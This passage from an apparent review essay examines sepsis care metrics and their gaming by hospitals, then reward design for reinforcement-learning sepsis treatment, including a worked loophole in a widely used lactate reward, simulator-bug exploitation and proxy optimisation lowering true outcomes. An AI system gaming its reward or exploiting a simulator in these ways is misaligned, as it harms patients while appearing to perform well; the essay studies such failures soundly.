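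Staff missed the lactate measurement more often than any other step. They measured lactate in 52% of patients, the same share who received every step, so the "compliant" group was almost the same as the group whose lactate was measured. A blood test can't halve mortality, but it may mark patients whom an alert doctor had already recognised as septic, and those patients may have been easier to treat. However, 74% of all patients received antibiotics in time, so only about half of the non-compliant group did. Late antibiotics could account for some of the extra deaths. Gao and colleagues concede that an unknown bias might explain both the missed steps and the deaths.

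The largest such study is by Townsend and colleagues, who analysed Medicare patients at more than 3,000 hospitals. Ford and colleagues, who reviewed 17 studies of SEP-1, call it the most compelling evidence in the measure's favour. Thirty-day mortality was 21.7% with full compliance and 30.3% without. Matching patients on factors such as age, other illnesses and severity reduced the difference to 5.7 percentage points, and stricter matching reduced it to 4.1. Even a four-point effect would be worthwhile, because it would save one life for every 25 patients.

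However, among patients with septic shock, 38% of those who received the full six-hour bundle died, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Patients in shock need more steps, so their care fails the measure more often, and they also die more often. Ford and colleagues suspect that non-compliance partly reflected severity in the main comparison. The bundle might instead work better before shock sets in, and a study of 12 hospitals found a benefit only in patients without shock. But a Korean study of septic shock alone found lower mortality with compliance, so the pattern isn't consistent.

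Rhee and colleagues' 2025 study shows how the confounding arises. Reviewers read the full records for details that databases usually lack. Among patients who failed SEP-1, 53% had no history of fever or chills, compared with 36% of those who passed. Patients who failed were also almost twice as likely to need a bedside procedure, such as insertion of a breathing tube, and 33% turned out to be ill mainly because of something other than a bacterial infection, compared with 21% of those who passed. A doctor has good reason to hesitate before giving two litres of fluid to a confused patient with heart failure and no fever, and such a patient is also more likely to die whatever the doctor does.

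Before adjustment, patients who passed had 40% lower odds of dying in hospital. The researchers then added these differences in stages:

| Adjusted for | Odds of death, passed compared with failed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
| Source of infection as well | 0.71 |
| Severity of illness as well | 0.86 |
| Complexity of the case as well | 1.08 |

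The apparent benefit disappeared, but with 81 deaths in the study, the last figure could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.91, which doesn't rule out a real benefit or a real harm. The study does show that a difference as large as the one Gao and colleagues found can shrink a great deal once someone reads the notes. In *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality*, Baghdadi, Brook and colleagues (2020) saw a similar change in 6,404 cases. Ford and colleagues report that mortality in that study was 2.9 points lower with the bundle before adjustment and 0.1 points different after it.

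Another way to avoid this problem is to compare hospitals instead of patients, because a difficult patient who fails SEP-1 counts toward the same hospital average as the easy ones who pass. Dierkes and colleagues compared 537 hospitals, covering about 250,000 Medicare patients, and found no significant link between a hospital's compliance and its patients' 30-day mortality. This isn't decisive either, because hospitals also differ in their record-keeping. But if full compliance saved one patient in 25, a comparison of that size should probably have detected it.

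### New York's regulations

The best evidence that sepsis rules can save lives comes from New York. After 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis in 2012, the state required every hospital to adopt a sepsis protocol and report its results. Kahn and colleagues, in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality* (2019), compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules. Across about a million admissions, hospital mortality fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjustment for patients' characteristics and earlier trends, New York's mortality two and a half years into the policy was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected (range 1.0 to 5.4).

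The comparison states make this design stronger than a single before-and-after series, because national trends such as growing hospice use should affect all five states. The unadjusted figures show a smaller advantage, 1.4 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the adjustment. New York also started with the highest mortality and had more room to improve.

Rhee and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2021. New York hospitals reported many more cases of sepsis after the regulations, and finding milder cases lowers the mortality rate without saving anyone. If 25 of 100 patients die, and a hospital starts to count another 25 patients with a 5% risk of death, its mortality rate drops to 21%. This is a serious problem for studies of New York alone, but it weakens Kahn and colleagues' comparison less, because sepsis admissions rose by 34% in New York and by 37% in the other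 four states. Milder cases could explain the result only if the additional patients in New York were less sick than those in the other states.

Rhee and colleagues suggest that, if the New York result is right, SEP-1 achieved so little by comparison because New York did much more than count compliance. The state ran education campaigns, required standard protocols and published figures on deaths as well as compliance, which made it harder for a hospital to look good on paperwork alone. New York also allowed six hours for the fluid, compared with three under SEP-1. An analysis of New York patients linked each hour of delay in completing the bundle to 4% higher mortality. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* cites this figure in support of software to raise SEP-1 compliance. But Ford and colleagues note that the analysis left out patients who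 never received the full bundle, so it compared early completion with late completion and can't show what the bundle adds.

### Antibiotics within four hours

Medicare had tried a deadline for infection treatment before. In the early 2000s it began to measure how often hospitals gave patients with pneumonia their first antibiotic within four hours of arrival. Medicare's records gave the rule some support, since older patients treated that quickly had died slightly less often. But doctors often can't tell within four hours whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, heart failure or a flare-up of chronic lung disease.

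The measure covered patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia. A pneumonia patient treated after five hours counted as a failure, but a patient who received antibiotics and turned out to have heart failure was not counted. A hospital could therefore raise its score by treating patients on suspicion of pneumonia, and unnecessary treatment would not lower it.

*Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted to one hospital as pneumonia cases before and after the rule. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. One hospital's records can't establish the national effect, but both changes are what one would expect from the scoring. Medicare later extended the deadline to six hours and eventually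 dropped the measure.

SEP-1 selects its cases in a similar way, from patients whose discharge codes include sepsis. A patient who receives antibiotics and two litres of fluid for suspected sepsis, but turns out to have only heart failure, is normally not counted in the score. The Infectious Diseases Society of America has pressed Medicare to revise SEP-1 for related reasons, and in 2023 it and five other professional organisations asked for outcome measures to replace it.

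### Blood pressure just under 150

From 2004, Britain's National Health Service paid family doctors according to several quality measures, including the share of their patients with hypertension whose latest reading was 150/90 or lower. In *Blood pressure recording bias during a period when the Quality and Outcomes Framework was introduced* (2009), Carey and colleagues found that recorded systolic pressures bunched just below 150.

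This pattern can arise without anyone inventing a reading. Suppose a patient's true systolic pressure is 154 mmHg and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 6. One reading has about a 25% chance of being 150 or lower. If the nurse measures up to three times and stops at the first reading that passes, the chance rises to 58%. Repeating a high measurement is good practice, since many people are tense when the cuff first goes on, but repeating only the readings that fail biases the record. Rounding 151 down to 150 also improves the record without lowering the patient's blood pressure.

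In *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension in the United Kingdom* (2011), Serumaga and colleagues examined the records of 470,725 people with hypertension. Blood-pressure control was already improving before the scheme began paying doctors in 2004, and it kept improving at about the same rate afterwards. The payments had no detectable effect on treatment, heart attacks, strokes or deaths. Doctors may already have been doing most of what the scheme paid for.

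### Better care, shifted effort and altered records

A score can rise because patients get better care, because staff concentrate on cases near the threshold, or because someone changes the record. New Zealand's emergency department target, which required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within six hours, produced a mixture of these. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) discusses a study by Tenbensel and colleagues that found gaming in at least four of the country's district health boards. Some hospitals moved patients to "short-stay units" that existed only in name, and some stopped the clock on patients who were still waiting.

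Hamblin and Shuker nevertheless accept that the target brought real improvement, at least early on. They describe gaming as something added on top of it, as happened with emergency departments and ambulances in Britain. New Zealand attached no formal payments to the target. Publication and pressure on managers were enough, which suggests that SEP-1's small share of a hospital's payment score is no guarantee against gaming. (The insurer in the earlier example of adversarial effects offered much stronger incentives.)

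The pattern of waiting times helps to distinguish these responses. If a department finds more beds and doctors, waits should shorten for everyone, whether they would have waited two hours or nine. If staff hurry patients along as the deadline approaches, many will leave just before six hours, and patients who have already missed the deadline may wait even longer. The hurried patients really do leave sooner, though someone sicker may be worse off as a result. Falsified times can produce the same cluster just before six hours, so an auditor needs a second record, such as the time a ward received the patient. Hamblin and Shuker warn that such checks also cost money. They would prefer hospitals and government to agree on local aims, because staff have less reason to game a measure they helped to choose. That is plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from agreements with British local councils,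 not from hospitals.

### Round numbers without a reward

Thresholds can change treatment even when nobody pays for meeting them. In *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues fitted models to hospital records to see how the risk of death changed with each laboratory value. They found sudden steps near round numbers that doctors use as cut-offs, where biology would suggest smooth curves. Some curves also ran the wrong way. For example, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, had a higher risk of death than those with severely raised levels, probably because doctors treat severe cases aggressively and leave moderate ones to wait.

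In septic shock, a MAP cut-off of 65 could separate two patients in the same way. A patient with a MAP of 64 gets norepinephrine and a doctor's attention, while one with a MAP of 66 gets neither, although the difference between them is smaller than a cuff's measurement error. If chance decides which side of the line a patient falls on, researchers can estimate the effect of the extra treatment by comparing the two sides almost as they would in a randomised trial. This works only while staff record the readings as they find them. Once a hospital has a reason to prefer 65 to 64, as British doctors had to prefer 150 to 151, some patients are just above the line because staff measured them a second time, and the two groups are no longer alike.

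## Reward functions for systems that learn treatment, and what they do in simulated patients

Hospital staff working under SEP-1 know the purpose of sepsis care, and many will treat a patient sensibly even when doing so earns no credit under the measure. A reinforcement learning program lacks this knowledge and learns only to maximize its reward function. Most published systems for sepsis choose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every few hours. Their designers have written several reward functions to represent helping the patient, which differ mainly in how soon after a decision the program gets a score.

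### Survival and predicted survival

The simplest reward depends only on whether the patient lives. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Komorowski and colleagues used in 2018 for the AI Clinician, a system for dosing fluid and vasopressors. It gives +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after sepsis began and −100 if not. Training also uses a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies the reward by 0.99 for each four-hour step of delay. A death after three days therefore counts as about −83 at the outset, so late deaths matter almost as much as early ones.

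Riachi and colleagues consider this design less prone to misspecification than the alternatives, since a program can't raise its score by improving a blood test. But a survivor who needs nursing care for life earns the same +100 as one who goes back to work. The score also depends on when survival is measured. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, rewarded survival of the intensive care stay, so a patient who left intensive care and died on a ward a week later would count as a success.

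The main difficulty is that rewards are sparse. Three days of treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions, each among 25 combinations of doses, but the program gets only one reward, at the end. It can't tell from one patient which of the 18 decisions helped. With enough patients the good decisions would stand out, but hospital records are limited. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) used 20,912 intensive care stays, which is very little data for this kind of learning, though a lot for a medical study.

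Designers therefore add rewards along the way. In an early example, *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Peng, Ding and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements. The reward for each step was the fall in the predicted log-odds of death (the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving), so a treatment earned points immediately if the prediction improved after it.

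The prediction is a weak basis for a reward because it estimates a patient's risk of death under the care doctors usually provide, and a new policy would provide different care. Riachi and colleagues mention a well-known example in which pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to get intensive care, so a model trained on the records can learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. A reward built on such a model would give a good score to a dangerous condition because doctors had responded to it so strongly. Peng and colleagues' predictor was also only moderately accurate, at 73% on test data. They concede that they used low predicted risk as the objective instead of survival because they could not reliably evaluate policies on survival itself.

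One of the policies that Peng and colleagues trained on this reward chose the highest dose of fluid together with the highest dose of vasopressor 3.8 times as often as doctors did. They suspect this happened because the neural network can assign high values to treatments that are rare in the records. The reward may therefore not be the cause, although the behavior resembles specification gaming.

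### Keeping blood pressure in a band

A reward for blood pressure gives feedback at every step and needs no prediction. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) used one in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, a study of whether hospitals treat some groups of patients differently from others. The reward was positive for a MAP between 60 and 80 mmHg and negative for a MAP below 60 or a systolic pressure above 180. Read literally, this rule gives neither a reward nor a penalty for a pressure of 140 over 72, a MAP of about 95.

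A more recent and more careful version is in Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, who built a collection of simulated patients for comparing learning methods. One set of these patients has acute low blood pressure. Their reward at each moment is

$$r = r_{\text{MAP}} - 0.8\,u^2 - 0.5\,\max(0,\ \text{lactate} - 2)$$

where $u$ is the vasopressor dose as a fraction of the maximum. The pressure term $r_{\text{MAP}}$ equals 1 anywhere from 65 to 80 mmHg and falls off with the square of the distance outside that band, reaching 0.84 at 60 mmHg, 0.36 at 55 and −0.44 at 50. Wang and colleagues explain that the flat top removes an obvious flaw. If higher pressure always earned more, the best policy could be to give the maximum dose.

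The effects of the other two terms are harder to see. For a patient with a MAP of 60 mmHg on no drug, raising it to 65 adds 0.16 to the pressure term, but a dose above 45% of the maximum subtracts more than that, so leaving the patient at 60 scores higher. For a patient at 55 mmHg, the break-even dose is 89% of the maximum. (Both figures assume that lactate stays the same. If low pressure later raised it, treatment would score better.) Neither result is absurd, given the trials in which higher targets led to more drug use and no benefit. But choosing 0.8 settles a question that doctors still argue about, and someone who read only the description "keeps MAP between 65 and 80" would not know this.

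Like the simpler reward of one point per hour, the pressure term doesn't measure blood flow, although the lactate term might detect a shortage. Wang and colleagues' results show something similar. They tested several policies on ten simulated patients and reported the share of time with a MAP of at least 65 mmHg. Among policies that made decisions at fixed intervals, those trained on each patient individually achieved 78%, with an average lactate of 1.9 mmol per litre, and those trained on groups of similar patients achieved 77%, with an average lactate of 3.2. The two kinds of policy did about equally well by this measure. The lactate difference could be chance with so few patients, but the average MAP under the group policies was 81 mmHg and varied greatly from patient to patient, which the share of time above 65 doesn't show. When policies could also choose the time between decisions,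 the shares did differ, at 96% for individual training and 62% for group training.

### Rewarding organ scores and lactate

The most influential formula for sepsis is the one that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017. They used records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, and divided each stay into four-hour windows. The reward for going from one window to the next is

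$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0]\; -\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}\; -\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta$ is the change since the previous window. The program gets +15 at the end of the stay if the patient survived and −15 if not.

Tanh roughly equals the change in lactate when that change is small, and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. Raghu and colleagues added it because lactate occasionally jumps by far more than usual, and they didn't want one such jump to outweigh survival. With tanh, no single change in lactate can add or subtract more than 2 points.

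Lactate dominates this reward, although researchers usually describe it as a SOFA reward. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol per litre adds 1.52 points, while a one-point improvement in SOFA adds 0.125. SOFA would have to improve by about 12 points, half its scale, to match that small fall in lactate. The level of the SOFA score hardly matters. The reward subtracts the same 0.025 per window for a patient who stays at 20, with most organs failing, as for one who stays at 2.

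The formula is nine years old but still in use. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to choose sepsis treatments and uses the same three terms, constants and ±15, with a penalty of 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. Other recent work keeps the organ score but changes its shape. *TECM* (2025) argues that SOFA is too coarse for a reward, since a platelet count of 102 scores the same as one of 149, while a drop from 102 to 99 changes the score by a full point. It replaces the steps with smooth curves. Wang and colleagues do the same for their simulated sepsis patients, as does *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), and both also subtract a penalty for vasopressor use. Smoothing removes the incentive to nudge a patient across a cut-off, a problem that round numbers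 also cause for human doctors, but it doesn't address what the score leaves out.

### A cycle that earns points

Capping each change in lactate creates a loophole. The calculation that follows is an illustration of the formula's arithmetic and does not come from Raghu and colleagues, who report no such behaviour. Suppose a patient's SOFA score stays constant above zero. Lactate starts at 6, falls by 1 in each of four windows, and then jumps back to 6:

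| Window | Lactate | Lactate term | SOFA unchanged | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 to 5 | +1.52 | −0.025 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | +1.52 | −0.025 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4 to 3 | +1.52 | −0.025 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 3 to 2 | +1.52 | −0.025 | 5.99 |
| 5 | 2 to 6 | −2.00 | −0.025 | 3.97 |

The program earns 6.09 points for the four falls and loses only 2.00 for the jump, because the penalty for the jump is capped. After the five small penalties, it has gained 3.97 points, although the patient is back at the starting point. In the opposite cycle, with a slow rise and a sudden fall, it would lose 4.22.

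A survivor earns 30 points more than a patient who dies, so each percentage point of survival is worth 0.3 points. Keeping lactate steady for the same 20 hours would earn −0.125, compared with 3.97 for the cycle. A policy that produced one such cycle would therefore outscore a policy that kept the patient stable, even if it raised the risk of death by 13 percentage points. Raghu and colleagues chose their constants so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final one. The cap ensures this for any single window, but it doesn't limit the total across windows.

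A program might never exploit this, because nobody can raise and lower lactate at will with fluid and vasopressors, and a program that learns from past records has data only on what doctors did. A more realistic problem is that many patients in shock have a sudden rise in lactate that clears over the following day, and the formula scores their course better than that of a patient who never deteriorated. A policy that delayed treatment until lactate jumped, and then treated well, could benefit from the same asymmetry.

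The 2026 language-model system has a partial safeguard, which limits the total reward for a whole course of treatment to the equivalent of −20 to +20 points. Survival earns 15 points, so the intermediate steps can add at most 5, slightly more than one cycle adds. The limit is much weaker when a patient dies, because the total starts at −15 and can still rise by 35.

### Potential-based shaping

A way to give frequent rewards without such loopholes has existed since 1999, when Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Riachi and colleagues explain the result. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every patient state a number, higher for better states. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must then be

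$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The name comes from physics, where the energy gained in going down a hill depends only on the heights of the start and the finish. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards over a whole stay add up as follows:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

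When the extra rewards are added up over a stay, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is zero for a patient who returns to the starting state, whatever happened in between. If the designer also sets the potential to zero once the stay is over, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on how ill the patient was on arrival. This total is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. They only give the program earlier feedback on whether things are going well.

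Applied to lactate, the potential could be −1.5 times the lactate level. Each fall of 1 then earns 1.5 points, and the jump from 2 to 6 loses 6, which cancels the gains. To limit the effect of extreme values, a designer can cap the lactate level before taking differences, for instance by counting anything above 10 as 10. The loophole arose because Raghu and colleagues capped the change instead. Their SOFA term is a plain difference, so it would cancel around a cycle if there were no discounting.

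Riachi and colleagues point out that Peng and colleagues' reward also lacks the required form. It comes close as described in words, because it is a difference between two predictions. The printed formula, however, multiplies one of the two log-odds by the predicted risk, which would prevent the cancellation and may be a misprint. The larger problem is that Peng and colleagues included no reward for actual survival. Shaping preserves the underlying objective, but their reward was based only on the prediction.

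For the same reason, shaping can't correct a final reward that excludes what happens after the patient leaves intensive care. The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, which a program with limited records won't necessarily find, and a poorly chosen potential may make the search harder. Still, this form of shaping is an easy precaution, and it is a little surprising that a 2026 system reuses the 2017 formula without it.

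### When the treatment is part of the score

Organ scores have another weakness as rewards that shaping doesn't remove, because SOFA's circulation item counts vasopressor doses. In the standard score, a MAP below 70 mmHg without vasopressors scores 1 point, norepinephrine at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute scores 3, and a higher dose scores 4. Suppose a patient has a MAP of 66 on a dose of 0.2. If the doctor stops the infusion and the pressure falls to 50, the score improves from 4 to 1.

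Counting a high dose as a sign of severe illness makes sense, since patients in severe shock get high doses. But if a program chooses the dose and is rewarded based on the score, it can improve the score by lowering the dose, even if the patient is no better. Wang and colleagues note in their description of MedGym that the score depends on the treatment as well as the patient's state.

In Raghu and colleagues' formula the effect is small, since a three-point drop in SOFA adds only 0.375 to the reward. It could be much larger in MedGym's simulated sepsis patients, for whom the reward at each moment is minus the smoothed SOFA score, minus a further penalty for vasopressor dose. The simulator describes these patients by bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, lactate and two measures of oxygen. It leaves out blood pressure, so a policy that stops the vasopressor gets no information about any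 fall in pressure. In Wang and colleagues' equations for the simulator, a vasopressor raises lactate, reduces urine output and has no direct benefit. Any benefit has to come from a neural network that corrects the equations to fit each patient's record. Several features of the simulator therefore favor giving less of the drug, and perhaps none favor giving more.

This is the reverse of the bedside problem, in which staff give too much vasopressor to reach a blood-pressure target. Whether a system makes this error or the bedside one depends on whether its reward is based on blood pressure or on dose.

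Raghu and colleagues' learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients than doctors gave, but the organ score is only one possible explanation. Raghu and colleagues suggested that too few patients had a SOFA score above 15 for the policy to learn from. Riachi and colleagues cite a related explanation from Gottesman and colleagues. In the records, very ill patients get aggressive treatment and still tend to receive low rewards, and almost none go untreated, which would have led to even lower rewards. This problem comes from the data, so a better reward would not fix it.

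A program could also improve its score through the timing of measurements. Riachi and colleagues imagine a system that avoids ordering blood tests because a test might reveal a worsening infection and lower its score. No sepsis system described here can choose whether to order tests, but MedGym lets some policies choose how long to wait before the next decision. If the penalty for organ failure applied once per decision, a policy could cut it by five sixths by deciding every 24 hours instead of every four. Wang and colleagues prevented this by adding up the penalty over time, so that waiting doesn't reduce it.

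### Experiments in which the true goal is known

This shows what a reward function permits. To find out what a program trained on it does, researchers need a setting where they know the true goal and can measure whether the program achieves it, which in practice means a simulator.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the experiments with nine proxies that Skalse and colleagues cite. The one medical experiment uses an extended version of a US Food and Drug Administration-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the program receives the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours and sets the next insulin dose. The proxy reward measures glycaemic risk, meaning the patient's risk of a dangerous episode of low blood sugar. The true reward also includes the cost of treatment.

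Training on the proxy lowered the true reward, but without the sudden collapse that Pan and colleagues saw in four other cases, such as a traffic controller that kept average speed high by stopping cars from joining the motorway. The experiment shows that a program trained on a medically respectable measure of the patient's risk can still neglect cost, and so depart from what a patient who pays for insulin would want. Because the reward measured that risk, the experiment doesn't show that the program made the simulated patients sicker.

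Pan and colleagues also varied how capable the programs were. Across their settings, larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In one video game, longer training improved both scores at first, then only the proxy. In medicine, a reward that worked with a small model in 2017 may therefore not be safe with a much stronger one.

*Correlated Proxies* uses the glucose setting again, along with traffic control, a simulated pandemic and a language model, to test a fix. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a reference policy that they trusted to behave reasonably. In every setting, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under this policy. When a program optimised the proxy freely, the correlation broke down and the true reward ended up lower than under the reference policy.

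Laidlaw and colleagues' repair subtracts a penalty for departing from the trusted policy. The usual way to measure departure is to compare the actions the two policies take in each situation. They instead compare how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. The difference could matter for insulin, where a program makes 288 decisions a day. Giving slightly more insulin at each one would look like a trivial change in actions, but by evening the patient's blood sugar might be at a level the trusted policy never allows. Penalising the situations reached gave a better true reward in all the settings, while the penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them. They also prove that, with a strong enough penalty, a policy that does well on the penalised proxy must improve on the trusted policy by at least a certain amount. The better the proxy tracks the true reward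 to begin with, the weaker the penalty can be.

In intensive care, the trusted policy would be usual care, so the penalty would keep the program close to what doctors already do, including their mistakes. If the best treatment for some patients is far from current practice, the program is unlikely to find it. That seems an acceptable limitation for a first system. A harder problem is that Laidlaw and colleagues trained their programs in a simulator, and they leave open how well the idea would work for programs that learn only from records.

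Shirali and colleagues ran the experiment closest to septic shock. Their simulated patients have a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and the program can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more are abnormal. The program receives +100 for a discharge and −100 for a death. The researchers hid this final reward in 90% of cases to imitate how scarce outcomes are in real records. They then added rewards for the vital signs and varied their weight.

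The program earned an average of 2 when the vital signs had a weight of 0.1, but −8 when they had a weight of 1, which was worse than with no reward for vital signs. If those averages count only the final outcome, a drop of 10 is equivalent to five more patients in every 100 dying instead of going home. Both programs had the same information, and the vital signs determine whether these patients live. Shirali and colleagues don't establish what the worse program did wrong. It may have kept patients with good vital signs on treatment, collecting points at each step, when it should have stopped treatment and let them leave.

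The small weight did help, which supports giving rewards along the way. But outside a simulator, nobody knows whether 0.1 or 1 is the right weight.

### Keeping objectives apart

Shirali and colleagues propose a two-stage method instead of adding the rewards together. In the first stage, the program considers many possible weightings of survival and the proxies, and removes treatments that look poor under nearly all of them. In the second, it chooses among the remaining treatments using survival alone, so the proxies can only rule treatments out. In the simulator, this method performed about equally well whatever weights the researchers started from.

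Shirali and colleagues also applied the method to MIMIC-III records, with changes in SOFA and lactate as the proxies. Moderate pruning cut the 25 dose combinations to about 12 per situation, and these included the doctor's choice 83% of the time. Stricter pruning left about four, which included the doctor's choice only 49% of the time. The method depends on the proxies being good enough to identify bad treatment, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. It tended to remove the combination of a high vasopressor dose and little fluid, which Shirali and colleagues call incoherent. But patients in the ARISE FLUIDS trial who got vasopressors early and little fluid did about as well as the others. SOFA goes up with the vasopressor dose, which may be part of the reason such combinations looked bad.

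Other researchers keep the objectives separate throughout and let doctors set the priorities. Riachi and colleagues discuss a system by Cheng and colleagues that decides when to order blood tests. It separately scores organ failure, whether a test led to treatment, how informative the test was and its cost. It orders a test only if doing so looks worthwhile on every score, with an allowance for each that reflects its importance. A flawed objective can still mislead the system when it is kept separate. Blood tests don't change a patient's organ-failure (SOFA) score, but patients with high scores get more tests. A program can learn from this that frequent testing of very ill patients is harmful.

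### Learning the objective from clinicians

If doctors can't write down what they want, a program might infer it from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the doctors' decisions would have been the best ones. Riachi and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues that applied this method to ventilation and sedation. The reward had seven weights, covering such things as stable vital signs and time on the ventilator. A policy trained on the inferred weights matched doctors' sedation doses 54.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a policy with all seven weights equal, even though the two sets of weights were very different.

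Doctors' behaviour is therefore compatible with many objectives, which could lead to quite different treatment for an unusual patient. The approach is also circular, because it assumes that the doctors were already treating patients as well as possible, when the point of the program was to do better. Learning only from patients who survived doesn't solve this, because they tend to have been less ill. Riachi and colleagues still think the method is a useful starting point for designing a reward, which seems about right.

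Asking doctors to compare treatments avoids part of the circularity, since they can prefer something other than what they did. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, built a reward of this kind for sepsis. Two programs debate a decision, one arguing for the dose the new policy proposes and the other for the dose an ordinary policy would give. They take turns citing facts about the patient, such as a lactate level, from a list of 44. A model of a human judge, which sees only the cited facts, decides which dose has the better justification. The new policy gains points if its dose wins and loses points otherwise, and the designers choose how much this counts relative to the ordinary reward.

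The judge strongly favoured the resulting policies, with little loss in their estimated performance on past records. Because the policies were trained to win the judge's approval, its preference is weak evidence that they would help patients. A dose can be easy to justify and still be wrong, and doctors could once have justified 546C88 convincingly from the way it works. More modestly, the approach can make a recommendation easier for a doctor to check. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) looks for preferences in written clinical notes.

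### What simulated patients lack

A simulator allows researchers to test a reward without risk, but its patients respond to treatment according to its designers' assumptions or the data it was fitted to. This is less of a worry for diabetes, where the effect of insulin on blood sugar is well understood, than for septic shock. Wang and colleagues built their sepsis simulator by fitting a separate model to each of 770 real patients. Each patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment given, so a model can reproduce the record closely and still be wrong about the effects of every other treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that more records of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. They offer MedGym for comparing learning methods and warn against using it to predict the effects of treatment.

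Their simulated sepsis patients also have no infection that a program could treat. The only available treatments are oxygen, fluid and vasopressors, so a program can learn at most the best way to support a patient while someone else gives the antibiotics. The simulator that Shirali and colleagues used does include antibiotics, but it represents the patient with only a few vital signs.

Programs can exploit errors in a simulator as readily as errors in a reward function. In Pan and colleagues' video game, the program was supposed to keep a plane flying as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some versions exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so it could not crash and did not need to shoot. A medical equivalent might be a dose that, for no physiological reason, stops the simulated patient from getting worse.

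An experiment by Oberst and Sontag, described by Riachi and colleagues, shows that missing information can do similar damage even when the reward is correct. They generated 1,000 patient records from a simple sepsis simulator, hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, and trained a program on the remaining data. The learned policy recommended stopping treatment for one patient whose glucose was dangerously low but whose other vital signs were normal. The program's model of the disease predicted that this patient would probably go home. When Oberst and Sontag ran the policy in the original simulator, it performed badly overall. This check required the simulator that produced the records, and no one has an equivalent for real patients.

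## Judging learned treatment policies from past hospital records

Researchers have no faithful simulator of real patients, so they mostly use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a learned policy would do using past records. Most claims that a program could treat sepsis better than doctors rest on these estimates.

### Reweighting past patients

A common method, importance sampling, weights each past patient by the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient got, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. Patients count for more if the new policy would choose their treatment more often than the doctors did. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 80 of 100 patients in the same recorded condition, and the new policy would give it to half of such patients at random. Each treated patient then counts as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of a patient, and each untreated one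 as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 patients.

| | Patients | Survivors | Weight, policy treats half | Weight, policy treats nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasopressor | 80 | 60 | 0.625 | 0 |
| No vasopressor | 20 | 18 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Survival | | 78% (actual) | 82.5% (estimate) | 90% (estimate) |

The 90% comes entirely from the 20 untreated patients. It is a fair estimate if they were otherwise like the other 80. If doctors withheld the drug because those patients looked better in a way the database doesn't record, 90% is too high. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding rarely holds, partly because doctors act on impressions they don't write down.

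Treatment in intensive care involves many decisions, and the method multiplies the ratios together. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write the estimate as

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

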